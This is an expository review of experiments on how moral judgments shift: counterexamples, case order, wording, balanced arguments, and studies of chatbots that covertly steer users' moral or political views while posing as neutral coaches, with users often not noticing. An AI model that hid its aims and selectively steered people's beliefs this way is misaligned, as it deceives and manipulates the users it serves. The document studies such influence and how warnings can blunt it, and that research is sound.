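A second critic is worth building only if hearing the first one changes people's views. Someone who hears the organ case could dismiss it, or decide that the surgeon should operate after all. Psychologists have studied how people respond in experiments without AI, most of which used trolley cases.

### One counterexample against one principle

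*A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) is the closest test of the running example. In the study, 195 people read six short stories online and judged what the characters did. One group read the organ case last. The control group read a story about incest instead of the organ case, and its last story had nothing to do with morality.

Everyone then used a slider to show how much they agreed with six statements. The first was a blunt version of S: when lives are at stake, people should use "whatever means necessary" to save as many as possible. The slider showed no numbers, which made it hard for people to remember their answers, but the computer recorded each answer as a score from 0 to 100.

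Although nobody pointed out that the organ judgment conflicts with the principle or suggested revising anything, people who had read the organ case agreed with the principle less than the control group did. The gap was 0.79 standard deviations, which psychologists count as medium to large. About six hours later, the people who came back rated the principle again without rereading the organ case, and the gap was 0.59. The drop could be due to chance.

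A second experiment repeated the first and added two groups who rated the principle only at the later session. The table reports both experiments as the chance that a random member of the control group agrees with the principle more than a random person who read the organ case. If the case had no effect, this chance would be 50%. The figures for the first experiment were converted to this scale by assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

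| Group | Straight away | About six hours later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 71% | 66% |
| Second experiment, rated twice | 82% | 80% |
| Second experiment, rated only later | Not measured | 67% |

The people in the bottom row hadn't rated the principle earlier in the day, so they can't have been repeating an earlier answer to look consistent. The organ case seems to have weakened their support for the principle before anyone asked them about it.

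Many people dropped out. Only 67 of the 195 participants in the first experiment returned, and the analysis of the second included 117 of the 373 who began. Those who returned had given similar first ratings to those who didn't, which is some reassurance that dropout didn't bias the results.

A bigger limitation is that nobody rated the principle before reading the organ case. The experiments compare groups, so they can't show whether a few people abandoned the principle or many became a little less sure of it.

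Some people may not have changed their values. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that a reader might agree to "whatever means necessary" without thinking of killing anyone. These readers would then have learned from the organ case what they were agreeing to. This is useful, but a critic who does it for S and not for K still leaves the person with an uneven understanding of the two.

The experiments also tested only one principle, in one direction, with a case that nearly everyone judges the same way. They don't show that the trolley case would do as much damage to K. An earlier experiment by Horne, Powell and another colleague found an even larger effect with a different case, but it also tested a principle about saving the most lives. Nobody outside this group seems to have published a replication.

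### The same cases in a different order

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested whether the order of cases affects professional philosophers' moral judgments. One pair included the switch case, where you divert a runaway boxcar from five people onto one, and the push case, where you stop it by pushing a heavy man into its path. Most people accept diverting the boxcar but reject pushing the man.

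The traditional explanation of the difference is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good result is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. In the push case, the man's body stops the boxcar, so his death is the means of saving the five. In the switch case, the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty.

After people had judged the cases, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether killing one person as a means of saving several is better than, worse than or the same as killing one as a side effect. Answering "worse" counted as endorsing the doctrine of double effect. A second pair of cases concerned moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely. Schwitzgebel's blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) gives the results.

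| Who answered | Endorsed the doctrine after the order that made paired cases seem different | Endorsed it after the order that made them seem alike |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, ordering one pair | 62% | 46% |
| Philosophers, ordering both pairs | 70% | 28% |
| Philosophy PhDs who work on ethics, ordering both pairs | 62% | 29% |

Every philosopher had seen the same cases before answering. The likely explanation is that people who see the push case first condemn it, and then condemn the switch case too because it looks similar. They have judged both cases the same way, so they have less use for the doctrine. People who see the switch case first accept it but still condemn pushing the man, and the doctrine justifies giving different verdicts on similar cases.

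Non-philosophers' answers about the doctrine didn't depend on the order of the cases. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them didn't connect the doctrine with the cases. If so, training made philosophers better at finding a principle to fit their verdicts, which made their principles more susceptible to the order of the cases.

The result for principles hasn't held up well, which weakens the strong support these figures seem to give List's claim that the order of questions can decide the answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested it again with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 59% endorsed the doctrine after seeing the switch case first and 62% after seeing it second. This small difference is in the opposite direction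 to the original 16-point effect, and the margin of error rules out an effect that large.

Unlike the original experiment, the follow-up had no moral luck cases, gave half the participants instructions to reflect, and showed half a "drop" case instead of the push case. In the drop case, pulling a lever drops a person through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. Only 66 philosophers both took part under conditions close to the original ones and hadn't heard of the earlier research, which is too few to settle the matter. The follow-up also didn't retest the combination of two pairs that produced the 70% and 28%, so for now those figures rest on a single experiment.

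Order clearly did affect verdicts on the cases themselves. Participants rated each action from 1, extremely good, to 7, extremely bad.

| Case | Average rating when seen first | Average rating when seen second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so diverting the boxcar went from slightly good to slightly bad.

In the 2015 study, people's views also depended on which case they saw. Among non-philosophers, 60% of those who had seen the push case endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 50% of those who had seen the drop case. Both cases use a death as a means, so the doctrine treats them alike. The push case is just more disturbing, because you use your hands. A critic choosing between two equally relevant cases could apparently change people's principles by picking the more disturbing one. Among philosophers,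 the gap was smaller and could be due to chance.

### Reflection and expertise

Half the participants in the 2015 study were told to think about arguments on both sides and how they would respond to variations of the case. They also had to wait 15 seconds before seeing the question. They took about twice as long to answer as the others, but order affected them just as much.

Familiarity with trolley cases didn't reduce the effect, nor did claiming expertise or a settled opinion on them. If anything, professors specialising in ethics showed a larger effect than other philosophers, though the difference could be due to chance.

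This bears on one of Lara's defences of the Socratic assistant, that people who learn to find flaws themselves will depend less on which flaws the assistant picks. Philosophers find flaws in arguments for a living, and the order of two familiar cases still swayed them. Lara could answer that nobody had taught them to watch for this effect, though a third said they already knew of research on how philosophers respond to trolley problems.

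The result is also some evidence against the idea that people can protect themselves by ranking their beliefs in advance and always keeping the firmer one when two conflict. The philosophers who said they had a settled opinion presumably thought they had such a ranking, but the order of the cases still affected their judgments.

### Strong verdicts pull weak ones

The push verdict barely changed with order, while the switch verdict moved by a whole point. List's model doesn't predict this difference. If people always stuck to their first answer and made later ones fit, those who had approved of the switch would then approve of the push, but most of them don't.

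In the running example, equal numbers of orders lead to the outlook built on K and the outlook built on S under List's rule. Real people would probably split less evenly. A critic who starts with the organ case may well turn someone against diverting the trolley, but one who starts with the trolley case is unlikely to persuade many people that the surgeon should operate. So an AI that leans towards K could influence people more by choosing the order of its counterexamples than one that leans towards S.

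Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, found the same one-sided order effect in five studies of legal cases with 1,023 people. In the first study, people imagined being a judge deciding whether a hospital patient who wanted to die and donate his organs could end his life on the premises. In one version the patient had multiple sclerosis, and in the other, long-term depression. People who saw the multiple sclerosis case first rated the request 58 out of 100 for acceptability, while people who had already judged the depression case gave it 43. People rated the depression case low whether it came first or second.

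In the second study, people unexpectedly judged a killing more harshly after judging a fairer one, apparently because the contrast made it look worse. In both cases, three shipwrecked sailors are starving, and two of them kill and eat the third. In the captain case, they draw lots and the captain, who loses, lets the others kill him. In the apprentice case, the captain and the mate secretly agree to kill the apprentice. When people judged the apprentice case first, they rated the killers' legal defence 52 out of 100 for reasonableness. When they judged it after the captain case, which most people judged leniently, they rated the defence 36.

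The direction of an order effect therefore depends on the cases, and researchers can't yet predict it well. Troop and Lagnado suspected that one case draws attention to facts in the other that people would otherwise overlook. But when they drew attention to those facts in different ways, they couldn't reproduce the effect. An AI exploiting order effects would have to learn by trial and error which sequences work.

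People may not notice when the order of cases influences them. In the shipwreck study, 61% said that the first case hadn't influenced their verdict on the second. Some of them were surely right, since an average shift doesn't mean that everybody shifted. Still, a critic can't rely on people to report that the order of its questions has swayed them.

Order may even have influenced the arguments that philosophers now treat as standard. In a comment on *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Mike Otsuka quotes his 2008 conjecture about Thomson's looping track, where the trolley would come back round if the workman's body didn't stop it. Most philosophers first met a case of this kind straight after the ordinary trolley case, and agreed with Thomson that turning the trolley is permissible. When Otsuka showed students in a lecture a pushing case and then a looping version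 of it, most of those who voted thought turning the trolley was wrong. This was a show of hands on a somewhat different looping case, so it is weak evidence. Schwitzgebel replied that a quick look at published papers had found no strong link between the order of the cases and the writer's conclusion.

Another commenter, Ezio Di Nucci, had tested Thomson's later three-option case, in which the bystander could also turn the trolley onto themselves. He reported that when people saw this case first, the intuition that an ordinary bystander may turn the trolley onto the workman disappeared. Thomson used the three-option case to argue that the ordinary bystander may not do so. Her readers can't easily tell whether they have followed her argument or responded to the order of the cases, and perhaps the two aren't fully separate.

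### Wording

Gold and List suggested that wording can change a decision by changing what people think of first. Wording did change decisions in a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, which included a choice between two programmes for dealing with a deadly disease or a nuclear meltdown. One would save a fixed number of people, and the other was a gamble with the same average result. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the description counted the people who would die, and 32% chose it when the description counted the people who would be saved. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%.

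Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five such effects. In one story, a man on a pier can divert a shark from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. Some people read that diverting the shark would result in "the five swimmers being saved" and others that it would result in "the fisherman being killed". The wording had a statistically significant effect on laypeople but not on philosophers. Wiegmann later accepted that this result wouldn't survive a correction for the number of tests. Across all five stories, wording influenced both groups, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

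This means a critic could give everyone the same counterexamples in the same order and still get different answers by describing the counterexamples differently, though the evidence doesn't show that wording works the way Gold and List proposed.

### Arguments on one side or both

Critics usually offer arguments as well as cases. Corral and Rutchick (2023), in *The effects of explicit reasoning on moral judgements*, ran four experiments, each with 800 to 1,030 people, on either the switch case or the push case (also called the footbridge case). In the first two, some people gave their verdict straight away, while others first read eight arguments and ticked the ones they were considering. The arguments either opposed the usual verdict, supported it or were evenly mixed.

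| Arguments read | Effect on the switch verdict | Effect on the footbridge verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All against the usual verdict | Less approval, both times | None the first time, more approval the second |
| Four against and four for | Less approval, both times | None |
| All for the usual verdict | None | None |

On the switch case, the balanced list moved people about as far as the one-sided list. Corral and Rutchick think people already look for reasons to support their first reaction, so listing those reasons adds little and only the opposing arguments are new to them. People who read the balanced list also ticked more arguments on their own side (about two on average) than on the other (1.6).

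If that's right, giving people an equal number of points for and against a view moves them away from whatever they thought at the start. This could be good, since they had probably neglected the other side. But a developer couldn't conclude that a critic was biased just because its users' views moved, or that it was balanced just because it gave each side equal space.

The results also suggest that one-sided criticism isn't always more persuasive than balanced criticism, at least over a few minutes with a trolley case that most people have no stake in. The results for the footbridge case are less clear. In the second experiment, only the one-sided list shifted people's views, as you'd expect if one-sidedness mattered. The other three experiments found no reliable effect in that case.

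The last two experiments added a two-minute wait. Waiting made no difference to people who had read no arguments. When people read opposing arguments about the switch and then waited, their approval fell further, from about 4.4 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale in one experiment and from 4.3 to 3.7 in the other. Waiting before reading the arguments didn't have this effect. People seem to need something to reflect on, which may explain why the 15-second delay had so little effect on Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers.

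A 2012 experiment by Joseph Paxton and colleagues had found something similar. A strong argument defending consensual incest between siblings was more persuasive than a weak one only if people had two minutes to think about it. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, part of a database of replications, lists two failed attempts to replicate the 2012 paper. The failure it describes doesn't count against the finding about arguments, because it concerns a different experiment in the paper, on whether doing tricky maths problems first makes people more willing to sacrifice one person for several.

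### How much people change anyway

People also change their moral verdicts without being criticised. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart, with only the characters' names changed. In each dilemma, participants rated whether to sacrifice one person to save five. On average, 49% of the ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint, from yes to no or the reverse.

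The organ case was one of the most stable, with 8% of people switching sides, compared with 20% in a case about gas. So a critic who attacks S with the organ case is using a verdict that people will probably still hold next week, which isn't true of every counterexample. The switch case wasn't among the six, but its sensitivity to order suggests it would be one of the less stable ones.

Changes of mind wouldn't be a concern if people had good reasons for them, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for a third round. People who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again. Only 16% said that thinking about a dilemma or discussing it had changed their mind, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Some of the other changes may be measurement error, since it's easy to click 5 one week and 6 the next. But measurement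 error explains small shifts better than reversals, which averaged about three and a half points on a seven-point scale.

This background drift can't explain the experiments on order, because random changes would affect both groups alike and mostly cancel out. But the drift does make it harder to say that a critic has moved a person away from "their" view, since about one verdict in seven was the opposite of the one the same person had given a week earlier.

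### A semester of philosophy

Twelve weeks of teaching might change people's moral views more than a few minutes of trolley cases. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) followed 137 students taking an introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton and 62 who weren't. At the start and end of the semester, the students gave their views on 12 controversies, such as eating meat, abortion and immigration restrictions. They also said how much each view rested on intuition or emotion, and how much on deliberation.

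The philosophy students' views moved about a quarter of a point more on a seven-point scale than the other students' views. The philosophy students were also more likely to switch sides on a question. The students had chosen their own courses, so people who were ready to change their minds might have chosen philosophy, although the two groups looked similar in open-mindedness and initial views.

Oktar and colleagues found that students who came to rely less on intuition changed their views more. Those who came to deliberate more grew more confident, but they didn't change their views more. Both measures are students' own reports of how they think, and the link with intuition is weak. A student who reported relying one point less on intuition moved only about 0.04 points further.

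If the finding is right, someone who has learned to distrust intuitions might keep S and give up the intuition that the surgeon mustn't operate. Most people in the experiments by Horne and colleagues seem to have done the opposite. A single counterexample and prolonged criticism might therefore push people in different directions. The Princeton study can't test this, because it measured how far views moved and not whether they moved towards principles or cases.

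### How large the effect is, how long it lasts and for whom

When a question has two possible answers, the difference between the percentages of people who give a particular answer under each order is the smallest share whose answer the order could have changed. The true share may be higher, because people whose answers changed in opposite directions cancel out.

| Question | One order | The other order | Smallest share affected |
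|---|---|---|---|
| Do the switch and push cases deserve the same rating? | 24% yes | 45% yes | 21 in 100 |
| Do the switch and drop cases deserve the same rating? | 46% yes | 70% yes | 24 in 100 |
| May the patient with multiple sclerosis end his life at the hospital? | 62% yes | 39% yes | 23 in 100 |
| Is killing as a means worse? (philosophers, 2015) | 59% yes | 62% yes | Possibly none |

When people don't hold a verdict firmly, the order of two cases can decide the answer for at least one person in five. A critic that always uses the same order pushes everyone who is open to its influence in the same direction, so among a million users it could change the overall balance of opinion a lot. The 14% who switch sides in an ordinary week would barely change that balance, because they switch in both directions.

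There is stronger evidence that the choice of counterexample changes people's agreement with moral principles than that the order of cases does. Reading the organ case lowered agreement with S in two experiments, and the effect was at least as large as most of the order effects on verdicts. The order of cases changed philosophers' principles in the 2012 study but not in the 2015 study. Developers concerned about one-sided criticism should probably consider which principles the AI criticizes first, then the order in which it presents cases.

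Little is known about how long these effects last. Researchers tracked the effect of a single counterexample for at most six hours, and in the studies of order they asked their questions within minutes. The philosophy students' views had changed by the end of the semester, but nobody checked them a year later.

Education does little to protect people from order effects. Firm verdicts about particular cases do seem to resist change, but a critic can use them to attack a person's other beliefs. Schwitzgebel recalled that ethicists who leaned towards consequentialism, the family of views that judges acts by their results, tended to show larger order effects, but he gave no figures. Most of the people in these studies lived in the United States or Britain, and their answers had no consequences for them. A person deciding whether to turn off a parent's life support has far more reason to think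 hard, and may also be less sure of what they believe.

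## Whether chatbots that ask questions shift moral judgments

The people in those experiments read cases on a screen without discussing them with anyone. A chatbot can ask for someone's reasons and choose its next question based on the answer. Many experiments have tested whether AI changes people's opinions, but in nearly all of them the AI argued for a position. Only one seems to have tested a chatbot that posed as a neutral questioner about right and wrong, and its design doesn't show how much the choice of questions mattered.

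### A neutral coach with a hidden direction

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Yue Teng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong asked 53 young adults about eight kinds of bad behaviour. Examples included a manager promoting a relative who does poor work and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants rated each behaviour from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated it again. In four of the eight rounds they talked about the behaviour. In the other four, the control rounds, they talked about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

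The chatbot's instructions described it as an ethics coach "with neutral position" and gave it a direction to push in. If the first rating was above 5, it had to raise mitigating considerations, such as the pressure the person was under or whether the harm was reversible. If the rating was below 5, it had to raise aggravating ones, such as foreseeable harm or the duties of the person's job. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. It had to raise these considerations through questions and comparisons, without revealing which way it was pushing.

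So a participant who gave the manager an 8 might get a fair question about family pressure, while one who gave the manager a 3 might get a fair question about the colleagues who missed out.

Two weeks later, 47 of the 53 rated the behaviours again. Only 26 of those 47 had initially rated any of the discussed behaviours below 5, so the results for stricter judgments come only from them.

| Average rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
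|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed stricter (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed more lenient (the same 26) | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Pushed more lenient (all 47) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control rounds (all 47) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Pushing people towards strictness moved them about two-thirds of the way to the midpoint of the scale, while pushing them towards leniency moved them at most a fifth of the way.

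Teng and colleagues chose behaviours on which people's judgments were easy to shift. In a pilot survey, people rated all eight near the middle of the scale and weren't very confident in their ratings. Five minutes of questions would probably shift a firm judgment, such as the organ judgment, much less.

### What the coach's results leave open

The chatbot nearly always pushed towards the middle of the scale. Someone who starts at 8 can move up one step but down seven, so if five minutes of thought makes people less extreme, their ratings will move in the direction the chatbot pushed even if its choice of questions has no effect. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, mostly used a similar rule and warn that before-and-after changes under it are not clean estimates of persuasion.

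Teng and colleagues tried to deal with this by splitting the control rounds into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Ratings in neither set changed reliably over the five minutes, so the immediate shifts were probably not just noise in the ratings. But the control participants had spent that time talking about pets rather than thinking about the manager, and no group discussed the manager with a chatbot that raised both kinds of consideration. A balanced discussion might have moved people just as far.

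The chatbot also did more than ask questions. It was instructed to supply one or two principles or pieces of common sense in each exchange, add considerations of its own, and invite the user to make a "minor adjustment" to how they saw the event. Some of the shift may come from this subtle advocacy. The chatbot was also not limited to true statements, although it was instructed to admit when facts were uncertain.

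Participants rated the coach no more convincing or likeable than the control chatbot. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants hadn't noticed the influence, but the ratings are weak evidence for that. It is hard to know what people meant when they rated how convincing a chat about cats was, and people can notice that a chatbot favours one side and still like it. The researchers would have learned more by asking a direct question, such as "Did the chatbot seem to favour one side?"

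The evidence doesn't support the claim that the effect grew stronger over two weeks. The claim is based on larger standardised effect sizes at the second measurement, but the ratings two weeks later didn't differ significantly, in either direction, from those straight after the talks. In the control rounds that began above 5, ratings fell over the two weeks although nobody had argued about them, while the ratings that the chatbot had pushed down stayed roughly the same. The gap between the two therefore narrowed, and part of the drop that looks like lasting persuasion would have happened anyway.

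Participants also said how much punishment each person deserved. Someone who had really come to think that the manager did nothing very wrong should want less punishment, but the push towards leniency didn't significantly change punishment ratings. The push towards strictness did so only at the two-week rating. Teng and colleagues reply that they told the chatbot to target immorality ratings and that punishment is a separate kind of judgment. That may be right, but the title's "moral values" overstates the result, because the chatbot shifted loosely held judgments about particular cases.

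The experiment gives a reason for concern. People changed their verdicts after talking with a chatbot that had secret instructions and a neutral manner, and they gave no obvious sign of minding.

### Chatbots that reason from one principle

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger pair of experiments that avoids the midpoint problem by assigning the direction at random. The researchers built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontological principles, which hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, much as K does. The other reasoned from utilitarian principles, which are closer to S.

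In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

The researchers used a method called process dissociation to score utilitarian and deontological thinking separately, because someone who refuses to approve a harm might do so out of principle or because they doubt that it would do any good. In ten of the dilemmas, the harm produces the better overall result, as it does when the surgeon operates. In the other ten, a similar harm does not. A perfect utilitarian rejects the harm only in the second ten, while a perfect deontologist rejects it in all twenty.

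The utilitarian score, U, is the share of harms that a person rejects when they don't pay off, minus the share that they reject when they do. The deontological score is the share rejected when they do pay off, divided by 1 − U. Suppose someone rejects nine of the ten harms that don't pay off and four of the ten that do. Their utilitarian score is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and their deontological score is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. (Lyu and colleagues had to leave out one participant who gave purely utilitarian answers, since U is then 1 and the second formula divides by zero.)

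The table compares the two groups after conversion to a scale on which people typically differ by about one point.

| Gap between the groups | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more deontological the deontological chatbot's users were | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| How much more utilitarian the utilitarian chatbot's users were | −0.06 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

The groups started out almost the same and people were assigned to chatbots at random, so the chatbots probably caused the gap. The gap remained after two weeks. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, though the deontological gap shrank by about two-fifths. They also conclude that people had internalised the chatbots' arguments. But the final test used the same 20 dilemmas people had discussed, so a simpler possibility is that some of them remembered what they had decided. New dilemmas would have shown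 whether they could apply the principle on their own.

The second experiment had 274 participants in the United States and added a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Each chatbot again strengthened the kind of moral thinking it used. The deontological one also lowered people's utilitarian scores, which it hadn't reliably done in the first experiment.

Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies that neither chatbot had been built to promote, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership and the death penalty. The researchers estimate that the deontological chatbot raised people's deontological scores, which lowered their agreement with ten of the policies by between 0.2 and 0.5 points on a seven-point scale and made them less willing to vote for each of the 11. The policies come from both left and right, and Lyu and colleagues suggest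 that deontological thinkers are reluctant to endorse any change that might involve doing wrong. They detected no equivalent indirect effect on policy views from the utilitarian chatbot.

Only half of that chain was tested experimentally. People were randomly assigned to a chatbot but not to a deontological score, so those with high scores may dislike new policies for some other reason. If the finding is right, though, an AI that repeatedly criticizes S but not K could influence votes without mentioning politics.

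Both chatbots reasoned from a principle throughout, so these experiments measure the effect of advocacy. They show that a conversation about 20 dilemmas can change people's principles substantially, and that the change can last two weeks. They don't show how much people's principles would have changed if the chatbot had only raised counterexamples to the other principle and let people draw their own conclusions.

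### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared hidden and open persuasion outside moral questions. Its 3,160 participants used a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

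Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. The one open conversation moved it by 21.

These figures fit what supporters of the open adviser had already accepted, that advisers might change more minds than critics do. They don't show that an argument is less persuasive when the speaker hides its purpose. The open conversation was entirely about economic policy, while the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, and many people can go eight weeks without asking a chatbot about it.

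Velez and colleagues conclude that most experiments exaggerate the danger of AI persuasion, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. This is less reassuring when the AI is a moral critic, because a person who asks it what is wrong with their moral views has chosen the subject, and every reply will be about it. The critic therefore has the person's undivided attention, as the open persuader did. If it doesn't explain how it chooses what to criticize, its influence is also hidden, as the covert persuader's was. These results don't show whether the critic's effect would be closer to 1 point or to 21.

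The covert chatbot also argued against whatever each person believed, so its effects would partly cancel out across a population, unlike those of a critic that always criticizes S.

Even large effects may fade. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI persuaders initially moved people by 12.9 percentage points and human experts by 7.3. When the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, the AI's effect had dropped to 1.9 points and the humans' was no longer detectable. The two teams working on moral judgments waited at most two weeks to follow up, which is too short to tell whether a change will last.

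### Suggestions that people are free to ignore

An AI can also influence opinions without arguing or asking anything. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) had people write about public questions while an AI offered sentence completions that favoured one side. The questions included whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In two experiments with a total of 2,582 people, the attitudes of those who used the assistant moved towards the side the suggestions favoured.

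Completing someone's sentence differs from offering a counterexample because it gives them no reason to change their mind. But the assistant left every decision to the user, who could ignore any suggestion and type something else. Defenders of the critic's role put a lot of weight on that freedom, yet people's views shifted even though they had it. Scientific American reported that users tended not to see the suggestions as biased or to notice that their own views had changed.

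### Forewarning

Telling people that a critic might be one-sided may not stop it from influencing them. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but "nothing helped", according to Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University who worked on the experiments and spoke to Scientific American.

Warnings have worked better in conversations. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. A label saying that the content was AI-generated made no difference, probably because almost everyone already knew that. Other participants saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the view it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. This cut the average shift in opinion from 12.6 points out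 of 100 to 6.3.

Orchinik and Rand found a similar reduction with a much vaguer warning. They told people that AI models can be confident without being balanced, can be prompted to persuade, and may present information selectively. The 3,208 participants then discussed housing policy or another political topic with an AI that was trying to change their minds.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested a message saying the model was biased against the participant's political party. In *Just the Facts*, a study on conspiracy theories, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) told some people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds.

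| Experiment | What people learned | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The suggestions would be, or had been, biased | No reduction found |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The content was AI-generated | No reduction found |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The same, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | Cut by about half |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can persuade and may be selective | Cut by about half |
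| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The AI was biased against their party | Cut by 28% |
| Costello and colleagues | The AI would try to change their minds | No reduction found |

One explanation for the mixed results is that a warning helps when people can use it to argue back. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who had seen the instructions argued back more, as did those in DiGiuseppe and Robison's. Arguing back is harder when the AI is completing your own sentence. Conspiracy theories are also a different case, because the AI could usually point to facts that settled the matter. Of the changes Costello and colleagues made to the chatbot, only telling it to persuade without evidence or arguments substantially weakened its effect. However, their warned group had only 132 people, and they had planned the sample to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed a smaller reduction.

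Moral criticism partly resembles both kinds of conversation. The organ case is a bit like a decisive fact, since people can check it against their own verdict and a warning gives them no reason to doubt it. But the choice between S and K is more like housing policy, where each side has good arguments and a listener who expects to hear only one side can ask for the other. Nobody has tested a warning on either case.

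A general warning that halves persuasion doesn't necessarily correct for bias, because the right correction depends on how many cases the critic tried, which the warning doesn't state. Orchinik and Rand also gave some participants the general warning plus the direction in which the AI would argue, and this protected them no better than the warning alone. The direction would have been very useful to anyone working out a correction, so the result suggests that people just became warier.

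In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, ChatGPT tried to correct participants' misconceptions about economic policy, and the message about bias made them less willing to give those misconceptions up. If a developer put a warning on every AI that critiques moral views, it might weaken the influence of fair critiques as much as slanted ones. We don't know yet, because every experiment so far has tested warnings on an AI that was trying to persuade. Orchinik and Rand didn't find that their warning lowered people's trust in AI generally, but they still want future work to make people more discerning, not just more sceptical.

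### The missing experiment

Horne and colleagues showed that one counterexample can weaken people's belief in a principle, but they tested only one principle and didn't use an AI. Teng and colleagues used an AI that claimed to be neutral, but the participant's first rating nearly always determined which way it pushed. Lyu and colleagues assigned the direction at random, but their chatbots took sides. An experiment could measure the effect of selection alone by having an AI that claims to be neutral give counterexamples in a randomly assigned direction.

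The study would start with people who accept both S and K, and a computer would randomly assign each of them to one of five groups, regardless of their first ratings.

| Group | What the AI raises | Does it state a view? |
|---|---|---|
| Critic of S | Counterexamples to S | No |
| Critic of K | Counterexamples to K | No |
| Advocate against S | The same counterexamples to S | Yes, that S is false |
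| Advocate against K | The same counterexamples to K | Yes, that K is false |
| Balanced critic | Both sets, in random order | No |

The most important comparison is between the two critics. Their users start with the same views and have the same kind of conversation, and the only difference is which principle the critic attacks. Any general tendency to drift, or to become less extreme after some thought, should therefore affect both groups equally. If the two groups end up with the same views, defenders of the Socratic assistant will have their missing premise, that the choice of flaws makes little difference. If their views end up far apart, the critic's choice of target determined what at least some users believe.

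Comparing each critic with the matching advocate would show how much an open recommendation adds. Costello and colleagues did something close to this for conspiracy theories. They told one version of their chatbot to give people relevant facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade them, and it worked about as well as the version told to persuade. If ethics is similar, stopping an AI from making recommendations would do little to limit its influence, because most of the influence would come from the material it selects. But conspiracy theories are usually false, so a one-sided case against them often leaves out little real evidence, whereas a one-sided case about S and K could leave out good arguments for the other side.

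The balanced group shows what people believe after hearing about problems with both principles. Their views may still shift, since Corral and Rutchick found that an even mix of arguments can change people's views too. Their views also may not end up halfway between those of the other groups, because the organ case is probably a stronger counterexample than the trolley case. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment with other pairs of principles before drawing general conclusions.

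Every AI in the experiment should make only true statements. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether falsehoods or selective critique had shifted participants' moral judgments. Researchers could write and check the counterexamples in advance, then read the transcripts for anything the AI added. The critics could still be unfair without saying anything false. A researcher quoted in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) said that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission", and the experiment would measure how much such omissions mislead participants.

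A cheaper version could replace the conversation with a single written message. Costello and colleagues found that one tailored message still reduced conspiracy beliefs, and fixed messages would ensure that the critic and the advocate used the same counterexamples. But fixed messages would remove the follow-up questions, which are the main point of a Socratic assistant, so the full version would still be worth running.

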